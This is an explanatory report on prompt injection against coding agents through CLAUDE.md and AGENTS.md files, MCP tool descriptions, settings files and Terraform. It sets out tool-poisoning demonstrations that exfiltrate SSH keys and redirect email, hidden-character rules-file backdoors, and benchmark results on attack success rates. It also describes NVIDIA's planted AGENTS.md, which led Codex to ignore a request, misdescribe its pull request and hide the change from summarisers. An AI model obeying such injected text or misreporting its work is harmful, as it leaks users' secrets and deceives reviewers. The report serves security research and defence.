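# Prompt injection through agent configuration, tool definitions and infrastructure code

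## How agents are configured and how text becomes an instruction

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or calling online services. The model on its own only produces text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how a model without tools suggests a list of steps and leaves the user to open the document, create the ticket and run the script. An agent program carries out such steps for the user. It sends the conversation to the model, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request.

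The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Gemini CLI (Google) and Copilot coding agent (GitHub) work inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. They read much of their configuration from files in that folder, and people other than the user often write those files. Someone who can change one of them, or a tool description that the agent fetches from elsewhere, may be able to redirect the agent or expand what it can do.

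### What the model reads

A model works from its context window, the text it can take in at one time. In a coding session, that text comes from several sources. One is the system prompt, which the maker of the agent program supplies and which contains the basic rules for behaviour and tool use. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt always loads first in Claude Code, and the user never sees it.

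Teams also write instruction files, plain text files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to record what they would otherwise have to explain every time, such as how to run the tests. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code delivers the contents of these files as a user message after the system prompt. Text that a stranger may have edited therefore reaches the model in the same kind of message as what the user types.

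The user's request comes next. The model also receives tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a schema of parameters, which it uses to work out what a tool does and how to call it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default lists only the names of tools from outside servers at the start and loads the full definitions when a task needs them. As the agent works, tool results accumulate, including file contents, command output, web pages and error messages. *Context*, from the documentation for another agent, OpenClaw, gives much the same list, but OpenClaw puts workspace files inside the system prompt, where developers usually keep their own rules.

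The model may soon be working from text written by the program's maker, the user, whoever last edited the instruction file, a tool's developer and a web page's author.

### Why a model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types a command into a web form, and the website's database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it can never interpret the input as a command.

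David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers train models to give priority to certain instructions, and they also wrap outside content in markers and run detectors over it. David C regards these measures as imposing a distinction on a technology that does not have one, and thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

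This argument is about guarantees and is compatible with models getting much better at ignoring injected text, perhaps nearly all of it. But an attacker can keep rewording an unsuccessful injection and trying again, so a model's low failure rate is less reassuring here than it would be against accidents.

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as if it were an instruction from the user or the operator (the organisation that runs the agent), when it came from someone else. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Security people call this indirect prompt injection, because the applicant has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later process. Their older term for the general pattern is "confused deputy", a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. David C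 calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

Unlike a CV, a configuration file such as CLAUDE.md is meant to give the agent instructions. This makes injection harder to handle, because even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still need to know whether the author of a given line had the right to instruct it, and the line itself rarely shows that.

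### Five files in one repository

Suppose a small company runs a parcel-tracking website, keeps everything in one repository and uses Claude Code. Its developers can change any file in the repository. An outsider can too, if a maintainer merges the outsider's pull request (a proposed change). Other people can influence Claude Code without changing the repository.

| File | Who else can change its effect | What reads it | When it takes effect |
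|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md) | Authors of any file that it imports | The model | At the start of a session |
| Settings file (.claude/settings.json) | Each developer, through a private file; the employer, through a file that overrides both | The agent program | At the start of a session; most later edits apply immediately |
| MCP server list (.mcp.json) | Publishers of the listed servers | The agent program | At the next session start, once the user approves the servers |
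| Build workflow | Authors of ready-made steps that it calls | The code host's build machines | At the next trigger, such as a new commit |
| Terraform file (main.tf) | Authors of shared modules that it uses | Terraform | When a person or a script applies it |

An agent usually loads more than one instruction file. Claude Code loads them from the folder where the developer starts it and from every folder above, then from subfolders as the model reads files there. An instruction file can also import other files, which can import more, to a depth of four.

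A settings file controls the agent program itself, including which commands need approval. According to Anthropic, once a team commits its shared settings file, everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins, though some of these take effect only after each person marks the folder as trusted. Claude Code watches these files while it runs, so an edit that arrives with a colleague's changes can alter the rules of a session already in progress.

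The server list names programs that offer the agent extra tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each entry contains either a web address or a command, which Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. Teammates who clone the repository see a prompt asking them to approve the servers.

The workflow is part of the build pipeline (CI/CD), a set of scripts that automatically test, package and publish the software when the repository changes. These scripts often hold publishing credentials, and some teams now run an agent as one of the steps. No one is there to answer when the agent asks whether to trust the folder, so Google's *Trusted Folders* describes an environment variable for Gemini CLI, a value set before the program starts, that marks the folder as trusted for the session without asking.

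Terraform is a tool for infrastructure as code, which *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) defines as describing servers, networks and other cloud resources in code so that teams can version and review them like other software. A Terraform file describes the desired end state, and Terraform works out the steps to reach it. For the parcel company, main.tf might define the web server, the customer database and the cloud role (a named bundle of access rights) under which the deployment script runs. Edits to the file take effect in the cloud only when the file is applied.

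All five are also just text. An agent asked to repair the deployment will read main.tf, including its comments, and a comment can carry an injected instruction as easily as a web page can.

### Persuading the model and configuring the program

Suppose the company wants to stop its agent from pushing code straight to the public repository. A developer can put that instruction in CLAUDE.md, which makes the model less likely to try. Or the developer can add a deny rule to the settings file, and Claude Code will then block the command whenever it is written in a form the rule matches. Anthropic says explicitly that text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model attempts but has no effect on what Claude Code allows.

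The same division holds for an attacker. Injected text works only if the model follows it, which can vary between models and from one day to the next, while a changed setting takes effect without the model's cooperation. Hooks are the clearest case. They are shell commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points in a session, and Anthropic recommends them because they don't depend on the model choosing to run them. Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security products, found that once a user has trusted a folder, project files can start programs in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex before the user types a first prompt.

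More than one vendor designs its agent this way. Google says that Gemini CLI ignores a project's settings in a folder the user hasn't trusted, and that its trust dialog flags settings that approve tools automatically or switch off the sandbox isolating the agent from the rest of the machine.

Only text that has to persuade the model counts as prompt injection in the strict sense. Studying it alone would be a mistake, though, because a settings change often completes an injection or makes one unnecessary. Suppose a planted sentence gets the parcel company's agent to attempt an upload of the customer list. Normally an approval prompt would appear, and a developer might well refuse. If the attacker has also changed the settings to allow uploads without approval, the developer never gets that chance. An attacker who can add a hook can have the hook upload the list without involving the model.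 Training the model to resist manipulation doesn't stop the hook, and a filter for manipulative language would find little to flag in a one-line permission rule.

### Authorisation scope

An agent's authorisation scope is the set of actions it can take without further human approval. The parcel company's agent might be allowed to read project files, run the tests and start the deployment script for the test site, but have to ask before installing a package. A change to somebody's file can alter this scope in three ways.

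Someone can add a line to CLAUDE.md falsely saying that the team has already approved deployments to the live site. The line doesn't change the program's rules, but it may be enough to cause a deployment if the deployment script could already reach the live site and only the model's habit of checking with the user prevented it. A false claim of permission can only lead to actions that the program and the credentials already allow, but in a session with approval prompts switched off, those can include most of what the developer can do.

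A setting can grant permission for an action, so that the program no longer asks the user to approve it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code combines the lists of allowed actions from different settings files, so a shared project file can add to the actions a developer has allowed without removing any. However, a deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in any other, and a project's allow rules take effect only after the user accepts the trust dialog.

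A credential or cloud role can carry a permission, and a change to it is easy to overlook because the agent's instruction and settings files stay the same. For example, someone might edit main.tf so that the deployment role may also delete databases. After the next apply, the script that the agent was already free to run runs with permission to delete databases, and so does any other command that uses the same credentials. Credentials can also affect which outside tools are available to an agent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard's specification, permits a server to offer different tools depending on the authorisation that comes with the request, so a broader access token can mean a longer list of tools.

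### The MCP exchange

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a common way to connect agents to outside systems. The agent program acts as the client and connects to servers, which offer tools. Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that, despite the name, MCP servers are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers.

The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns their definitions, such as a tool called get_weather with a one-line description and a location parameter. The client passes these definitions to the model. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks get_weather and fills in the location. The client then sends the call to the server, and the server's answer goes into the conversation for the model to read. The list can change later. Since the July 2026 version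 of the protocol, which also removed the opening handshake and sessions, servers attach a time limit to the list so that clients know how long they can reuse a copy (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification's example sets the limit to five minutes.

The important step for security is when the definitions reach the model. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that clients pass the definitions on without validation and that the model processes a description as ordinary language, so a description can contain instructions (tool poisoning). The company's server list therefore works in both of the ways described above. The agent program follows the list by starting the server, and the server then supplies text that may influence the model. The specification recommends, but does not require,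 that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and it leaves the interface to whoever builds the client.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project observed in March that people routinely use tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on all the tools in the session. A server that only reads private files and one that only sends messages may each look harmless, but an agent using both can leak the files.

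### How files and definitions spread

All of this spreads through the software supply chain, which is the packages, repositories, registries and build systems that deliver software to its users. The simplest way it spreads is by someone copying a repository. Anyone who forks the parcel company's repository, making an independent copy to develop further, gets all five files along with the code. If the company later removes a bad line from CLAUDE.md, the forks keep the line until their owners adopt the change.

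Instructions can also move between agents from different companies. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), Copilot coding agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md files. Anthropic says Claude Code can load AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md. Claude Code's command for generating a first CLAUDE.md also incorporates relevant parts of any Cursor or Copilot rules it finds. An instruction planted for one agent may therefore steer another that its author didn't intend to target.

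Packages bring in code that the repository doesn't contain. Anthropic's beginner's guide includes an example server that controls a web browser, and the command for starting it specifies the latest version of the package and skips the installation prompt. This is convenient, but it lets the publisher change what runs on the developer's machine without any change to the server list in the repository. Pinning a dependency to one exact version or content hash prevents this, but the developer misses updates until someone changes the pin.

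Registries, the public catalogues where people find packages and servers, can be very large. Huang and colleagues counted more than 18,000 servers on a single marketplace about a year after MCP appeared. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, a figure that better reflects how widely developers build on the protocol than how many people use it. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, compare the situation with npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Those registries grew by being open to everyone, and adopted stronger signing and publisher checks after malicious packages forced them to.

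## Instructions hidden in MCP tool descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term "tool poisoning" for prompt injection through a tool definition and demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent. Invariant Labs sells security software for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the result, but the demonstration is simple and other researchers have since repeated it.

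### The arithmetic tool

The demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers. Besides the numbers, it took a text input called "sidenote", which addition doesn't need. The tool's description began with a normal sentence about adding numbers. Below that were instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer and put their contents in the sidenote, along with a false claim that the tool wouldn't work otherwise. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which typically includes credentials for those servers. The other was a private SSH key, which can give whoever holds it access to other machines. The description also included instructions not to mention the files and to talk about the mathematics of addition instead.

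The attack went like this:

1. Cursor connected to the server, fetched the description and passed all of it to the model.
2. The user asked for a simple sum.
3. The model had Cursor read the two files, then wrote a call to the tool with their contents in the sidenote.
4. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call. The dialog showed a short summary, and even its expanded view left out the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.
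5. The user confirmed, and Cursor sent the numbers and the files to the malicious server.

The user did give consent, but only to a sum. Cursor was asking for approval of one thing and sending another.

Seven months later, in November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried a near-copy of the tool on seven agent programs, and Cursor 1.6.45 again read the files and passed them on without a warning. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue blocked the attack, while Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow gave only partial protection. Claude Desktop and Cline included the full input in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to see all of it.

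Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of program matters more than the choice of model. That conclusion is hard to draw from their test, because they attribute the three successful defences to refusals by the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they ran Cursor on its default selection of models.

### Acting before any call

A malicious tool can do harm even if nobody calls it. *Jumping the line*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, explains that the tool's description enters the model's context when the program connects to the server, and from then on it can affect anything the model does.

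Trail of Bits wrote a description for a tool that supposedly reported on the user's computer. According to the description, the computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. The description also listed questions for which the model should apply this rule without calling the tool. Claude Desktop and the other programs that Trail of Bits tested followed the rule when they used other tools. Trail of Bits had no fix and advised users not to wait for one.

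Asking the user to approve each tool call doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't require a call to the malicious tool. The user may still see the altered command, but many coding agents can run commands without asking. Trail of Bits also notes that people tend to use AI for tasks at the edge of their expertise, where they would struggle to notice something extra in a command.

Agents that load full tool descriptions only on demand, such as Claude Code, are somewhat less exposed, but once a description is loaded, it can affect the rest of the session as in any other agent.

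### Steering another server's tool

MCP keeps the connections to different servers separate, so one server can't send a message directly to another. But the model reads text from all of them and writes the calls to all of them, so it can pass text from one server to another.

The second experiment by Invariant Labs relied on this. Cursor had two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another fake addition tool. The description of the addition tool claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker. When the user asked Cursor to email a recipient they had named, the message went to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. A user who looked through the session afterwards would find one call to the trusted tool, with the attacker's address in its arguments,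 and no sign of the malicious server.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, in a formal model of an agent, that cutting off the server that supplied the text is not enough to stop shadowing. The harmful call goes to the mail server, which is still available. A stricter rule would withdraw every tool except the user's own send tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. This would block the redirected email, but the agent reads tool descriptions first, so the rule would apply from the start of the session and leave the agent able to do very little.

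Criminals or pranksters have already tried tool poisoning outside the laboratory. Fogel (2026) described a live campaign in *Deadbugz*, written for Pillar Security, which sells AI security products. The campaign included 23 pull requests, but no project had merged any of them when Fogel checked.

### A poisoned definition, field by field

Suppose the parcel company's developers add a server with a tool that calculates a parcel's volume. The definition below is invented, and the bracketed capitals mark where an attacker's text could go.

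```json
{
  "name": "parcel_volume",
  "description": "Calculates a parcel's volume. [INJECTED TEXT]",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "length_cm": { "type": "number" },
      "width_cm": { "type": "number" },
      "height_cm": { "type": "number" },
      "remark": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Optional remark. [OR INJECTED TEXT]"
      }
    },
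    "required": ["length_cm", "width_cm", "height_cm"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

**Name.** A tool's name may be most of what the user sees in an approval dialog. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends unique names only within a single server, so a malicious server can offer a tool with the same name as a trusted tool. The specification also recommends that programs tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server prefix to each name.

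The MCP specification defines a tool's description as a "human-readable" account of what the tool does. In practice, the model is its main reader, and many users never see it.

The **parameter schema** lists the inputs that the model has to supply. A program can check that the length is a number, but "remark" accepts any text, including the contents of a private file. It serves the same purpose as the sidenote in the Cursor demonstration. Each parameter can also have its own description, so a reviewer who reads only the main description may miss an injection there.

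**Annotations** are hints about the tool's behaviour. Here they describe the tool as read-only and as having no contact with the outside world. If the hints are missing, the program should assume that the tool may destroy data and communicate with outsiders, so an attacker who controls the server has a reason to include them. A program that relied on the read-only hint might skip the approval prompt.

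The specification requires programs to distrust annotations unless they trust the server, but according to the Model Context Protocol project, most programs trust any server the user has installed. Accurate annotations wouldn't solve the problem either, because the harm comes from what the model does before the call and what it puts in the remark. The volume calculator may change nothing, just as Invariant Labs' tool really did add two numbers.

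### MCPTox

The demonstrations show that tool poisoning is possible but do not measure how often it works. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They wrote 1,348 test cases, each pairing a harmless user request with a poisoned tool, and ran them on 20 model configurations.

On average, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of valid runs. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest success rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was mostly because the model ignored the injected text, with no sign that it had recognised a threat.

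The test cases followed three patterns. In the first, a tool with an everyday purpose, such as telling the time, had a description containing an instruction to call a more powerful tool first. This worked 36.7% of the time. In the second, the poisoned tool was presented as a background security check and set a rule for all file operations, which worked 26.7% of the time. The third pattern changed one argument in a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and was the most successful at 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is harder for a model to detect because the call still matches the request.

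Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older test that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for their own cases. A tool result arrives mid-task and is the latest thing the model has read, whereas a description arrives at the start, among many others, so a bare command there doesn't tell the model when to act. Wang and colleagues' own injections specified when to act and gave a plausible reason for doing so.

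More capable models were often more vulnerable. The attack success rate against Qwen3-8b rose from 14.0% to 41.8% when the researchers switched on its reasoning mode. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following. If this held in general, developers' efforts to improve instruction-following would also make models more vulnerable. But the models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and the pattern has not held for all later ones.

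### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). Shaikh and Montaruli work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring and security software. They tested whether protection comes from the model or from the framework, the library that developers use to connect a model to its tools. They compared twelve setups: eleven frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, and OpenAI's API without a framework. They tested each setup with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, and ran all 9,720 combinations from 22 to 24 July 2026.

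In each run, the agent had access to two servers. The legitimate one offered five tools for reading, writing and listing files and making two kinds of web request. The malicious one supplied the poisoned tools for that scenario. Shaikh and Montaruli planted a file containing a secret in the agent's workspace and set up a test web server to stand in for the attacker's. They then gave the agent a harmless task.

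A run counted as a successful attack if either of two automatic checks found a match. One searched the agent's tool calls for the address of the test server, the secret or an attempt to read the planted file. The other searched the test server's log for incoming requests. A call that the model wrote but the framework never carried out did not count. Shaikh and Montaruli reviewed 1,259 transcripts by hand, including every disputed one, and report that their judgements converged on those of the checks.

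After they removed errors and unsupported combinations, 9,215 runs remained. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 22.9%.

The framework made little difference. Nine of the twelve setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the one without a framework, at 25.3%. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found none that deliberately checks tool descriptions. They sent five reports to four vendors, which rejected all of them, so no fix followed.

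Three frameworks fell outside this range, all for incidental reasons:

- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing call that the injected text asked for, although the model still wrote it. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against reading this as a security feature.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to load two tools with the same name. This stopped 250 runs before the model saw anything. Without those runs its rate would be 25%, the same as most of the others, though on a smaller set of scenarios.
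- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as Python code and has it write code in return, which Shaikh and Montaruli think gives injected text more room to work.

The averages leave out some variation. The success rate differed between the best and worst of the nine similar setups by about 10 percentage points for a typical model and by 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. So the choice of framework may still matter to a developer who has already chosen a model.

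Differences between models were much larger. Claude Fable 5 followed the injected text in 2 of 465 scored runs (0.4%), and Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also had rates below 2%. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 12.4%, close to the rates for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both had rates of about 44%.

Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic's newest models did far better than its previous ones, but attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2 (43.7% against 21.6%). Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference most likely comes from how much effort each company puts into training its models to resist such attacks, though they didn't test this.

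A low rate can also mean that a model was bad at using tools. The study didn't measure whether the agents could complete the tasks without an attack, so a model that hardly ever called a tool would look very safe. This may have happened with DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%) and Gemma 3 27B (4.1%). Their rates didn't vary across the nine similar setups, which would be odd for models using tools normally.

### What the successes consisted of

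The 22.9% covers outcomes of very different severity, which Shaikh and Montaruli sort by the strength of the evidence.

| What happened | Runs | Share of successes | Share of scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the test server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the test server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent carried out a suspicious call, but nothing reached the test server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
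| All successes | 2,113 | 100% | 22.9% |

The researchers confirmed a leak of the secret in about one in 36 scored runs. The 22.9% attack success rate is about eight times the confirmed leak rate.

The rate of leaks under realistic conditions could also be well above 2.8%. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the third row, the agent put the test server's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools were stubs that recorded the call and returned a reply without sending anything over the web. In a real attack, the malicious server would receive whatever the model put in such a call, which is how the files were leaked in the Cursor demonstration. The published totals don't show how many of these calls contained the secret.

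In another 290 runs, the agent only read the planted file. That is weaker evidence, because nothing left the machine and the study had no unpoisoned runs to show how often an agent would open the file anyway. In the last 14, the agent used a tool that the scenario had prohibited.

The runs in the first two rows are also relevant to shadowing. Only the legitimate server's web tools could reach the test server, so in all 742 of those runs, text from one server had led the agent to misuse a tool from another.

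### Why the two studies don't compare

The 72.8% from MCPTox and the 49.7% from Shaikh and Montaruli's 2026 study do not show that the worst models have improved, because the two studies counted different things. Shaikh and Montaruli call the 49.7%, their highest single-model rate, the comparable figure, and using it does avoid comparing a maximum with an average.

MCPTox counted a success when the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the malicious action. Wang and colleagues scored calls to the poisoned tool itself as failures, because the attack was no longer stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of their failures. Shaikh and Montaruli counted calls to the malicious server's tools as successes, and these made up about half of their successes. They also counted a call as a success only if the framework carried it out, which MCPTox did not require.

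DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later study. A difference that large is much more likely to come from how the researchers connected the model to tools, which attacks they used and how they scored the results than from any improvement in the model's resistance.

Scoring can even go wrong within a single experiment. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own earlier test of poisoned tool definitions on four small models. Their scoring program was told which runs were poisoned and could record a successful attack only in those. If an agent used two tools to do exactly what the user wanted, the program therefore recorded a benign success in a clean run but a successful attack in a poisoned one. When they scored behaviour alone, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be ordinary completed tasks, leaving only three transfers of protected data and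 one case of unauthorised forwarding. Their 10,200 runs also amounted to only 180 distinct requests, because the models gave identical answers whenever the researchers repeated a request.

### Naming the attack and then complying

Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injected text in 10 of its 527 scored runs. In 4 of those runs, it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

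Four runs are too few to estimate how common this is, and the study doesn't explain why it happens. The runs do show that a model can recognise an attack and still follow it. A monitoring system that saw the warning in the transcript and assumed the model had stopped would have been wrong in these cases. More often, models that recognised the attack refused to follow it. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, and followed the injected text in 8 of 530 runs.

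### Limits of the 2026 results

Shaikh and Montaruli ran every combination twice, and the overall rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the two runs. The rates for particular kinds of attack are less reliable because many of them rest on a single scenario, including the highest (51.9%, for an attack on parameter binding) and the lowest (0%, for an attack using hidden characters).

Some of the setup was artificial. Each run consisted of one user request, so the results are weak evidence about long sessions. When two tools had the same name, the researchers' own code for five of the frameworks kept the malicious version, which affected up to 14 scenarios. Claude Fable 5's result leaves out dozens of runs in which the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Those runs hardly count as successful attacks, but the filter stopped them before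 the model's own judgement could be tested.

The most important limit is that the 45 scenarios were fixed. The researchers based the attacks on published techniques and gave every model the same text, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. A real attacker can adapt. Shaikh and Montaruli cite AdapTools, an attack system that adjusts its text and its choice of tools and reportedly succeeded more than twice as often as fixed attacks. The 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 measures how it handles known attacks, and an attacker working specifically on it could have a considerably higher success rate.

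## Instruction files in repositories and folders

Injected text in a tool description has to justify its request, for example by giving a reason why an addition tool should read a private key. Injected text in an instruction file needs less justification, because the file is supposed to contain instructions for the agent. An attacker can phrase the injection as a coding convention and put it among the project's real ones. Getting the agent to read the file is harder.

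### The Rules File Backdoor

Cursor calls its instruction files rules files. Developers often copy them from public collections, forum posts or project templates. In *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, Karliner (2025) showed how an attacker could use this habit to get bad code into other people's software. Karliner wrote it for Pillar Security, an AI security company that offers a scanner for such files.

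Pillar wrote a rules file that looked like ordinary advice on HTML but contained hidden instructions, written in characters that the model can read but people can't see. When a developer then asked Cursor for a simple web page, Cursor added a line that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. In the hidden text, Pillar had presented this line as a security requirement and told the agent not to mention it, and Cursor left it out of its reply. Pillar also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot.

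This attack doesn't need to run anything harmful on the developer's machine. The agent writes a file that the developer asked for, so command approval prompts don't stop it. The attack puts later visitors to the page at risk.

Once a team commits the rules file, it affects every later session of everyone who works on the project. A fork copies both the bad code and the instruction that produced it. Suppose the parcel company forks such a project, notices the strange script and deletes it. If nobody traces the script back to the rules file, the agent may well add it to the next page.

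Neither Cursor nor GitHub treated this as a vulnerability in its product. Pillar reported it to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained this after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing what Copilot suggests. On 1 May, it added a warning on github.com for files that contain hidden text, but this doesn't help when a malicious rule is written in visible text.

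Pillar's demonstration shows that a rules file can make an agent insert one particular line, but the best evidence so far suggests that it isn't easy to make an agent's code less secure in general this way. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote instruction files that presented it as good engineering to remove safety checks, such as the check that a program isn't reading past the end of a list. They wrote a mild and a forceful version for each of 12 kinds of weakness. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and an agent called OpenCode with two Chinese models, completed 36 programming tasks with and without the files. The researchers tested each result with an input known to crash the vulnerable version.

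The malicious files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and the code got slightly more secure in four of the six comparisons. In 30 of 204 pairs, only one version was secure. It was the version without the malicious file in 15 pairs and the version with it in the other 15, the split expected by chance. Each agent did each task only once per condition, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

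One plausible reason for the difference from Pillar's result is that an instruction to add a specific line is much clearer than one to leave out checks the model has learned to write. The models were also more than a year newer.

Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it wrote that it had left out checks because of instructions in CLAUDE.md and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. OpenCode mentioned the file almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. Claude Code might also disclose less if the file contained an order to stay silent, as Pillar's did. Recognising the attack didn't reliably make the code safer. In 18 sessions the model called the file an attack in its reasoning. Compared with the run without a file, the code went from secure to insecure in three of these sessions and from insecure to secure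 in two.

### A dependency that writes the file

A team that reviews every instruction file before accepting it can still miss one created while an agent is running. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a software package wrote such a file after OpenAI's Codex had started work.

NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to find weaknesses, wrote a small program that printed a greeting and a library that the program depended on. When Codex built the program in its isolated environment, the library's code ran and checked for a variable that marks that environment. If the code found the variable, it wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. On a developer's own computer the code did nothing unusual, so somebody trying out the library there would have had no reason to suspect it.

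The developer asked Codex to change the wording of the greeting. The planted file contained instructions to ignore any such request, insert a five-minute pause at the start of the program instead, and describe the pull request as if it made the requested change. Codex followed these instructions. It also added a code comment with an instruction for any AI system summarising the pull request not to mention the pause, and the summary left it out. The greeting is unchanged in the modified program that NVIDIA published.

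NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond a compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would see the change in the diff, the line-by-line record of a pull request's changes. On 19 August it concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk a compromised dependency already poses, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a malicious dependency already lets the attacker run code.

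OpenAI's argument about access is strong. A library that runs during the build could edit the source files. It is also part of the finished program, so it could pause the program, or do something much worse, without any change to those files. The diff also shows the pause, right under a comment that should alarm any human who reads it.

The instruction file still helps the attacker hide the change, which comes from the developer's own agent with a description that matches the request. A reviewer with many pull requests may use the descriptions to decide which ones to read closely. The file also saves the attacker work. A library that rewrote source code by itself would need to handle every project it was installed in, whereas a general instruction lets the agent read the project and adapt. NVIDIA made a similar point to OpenAI when it replied to the questions.

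The agent may also be able to do things that the library can't. In NVIDIA's test, Codex had no internet access, but it could open a pull request, and NVIDIA notes that an attacker might use the automatic checks on pull requests to run code in GitHub's workflows. Suppose the parcel company builds its website in a container with no network connection, but its agent has a tool for sending email. A malicious library inside the container can't send the customer list anywhere itself, but if it can write an instruction file that the agent obeys, it may be able to get the agent to email the list. So OpenAI's answer fits the set-up that NVIDIA tested fairly well, but it fits less well the more an agent's permissions exceed the build's.

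### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Forever sells monitoring software for agents. The report also covers experiments that the company ran afterwards, which support rather different conclusions from the original finding.

*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes a coding agent that tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package, while working in the Downloads folder on a customer's machine. Forever's software recognised the package and blocked the installation before any of its code ran. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file that was aimed at Codex and looked like engineering notes. According to Markovic, the 13 KB file's length and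 dullness helped the attack, because agents refuse a short request to install the package. npm has since removed function-color.

In the live case, somebody wrote a file like this for Codex and an agent acted on it, but nobody knows how the file got there. Forever built a web page that saved a file to the Downloads folder without a click or any permission, with a name and contents set by the page. A website is therefore a plausible source, but there is no evidence that one planted the customer's file, and someone could also have downloaded it along with something else.

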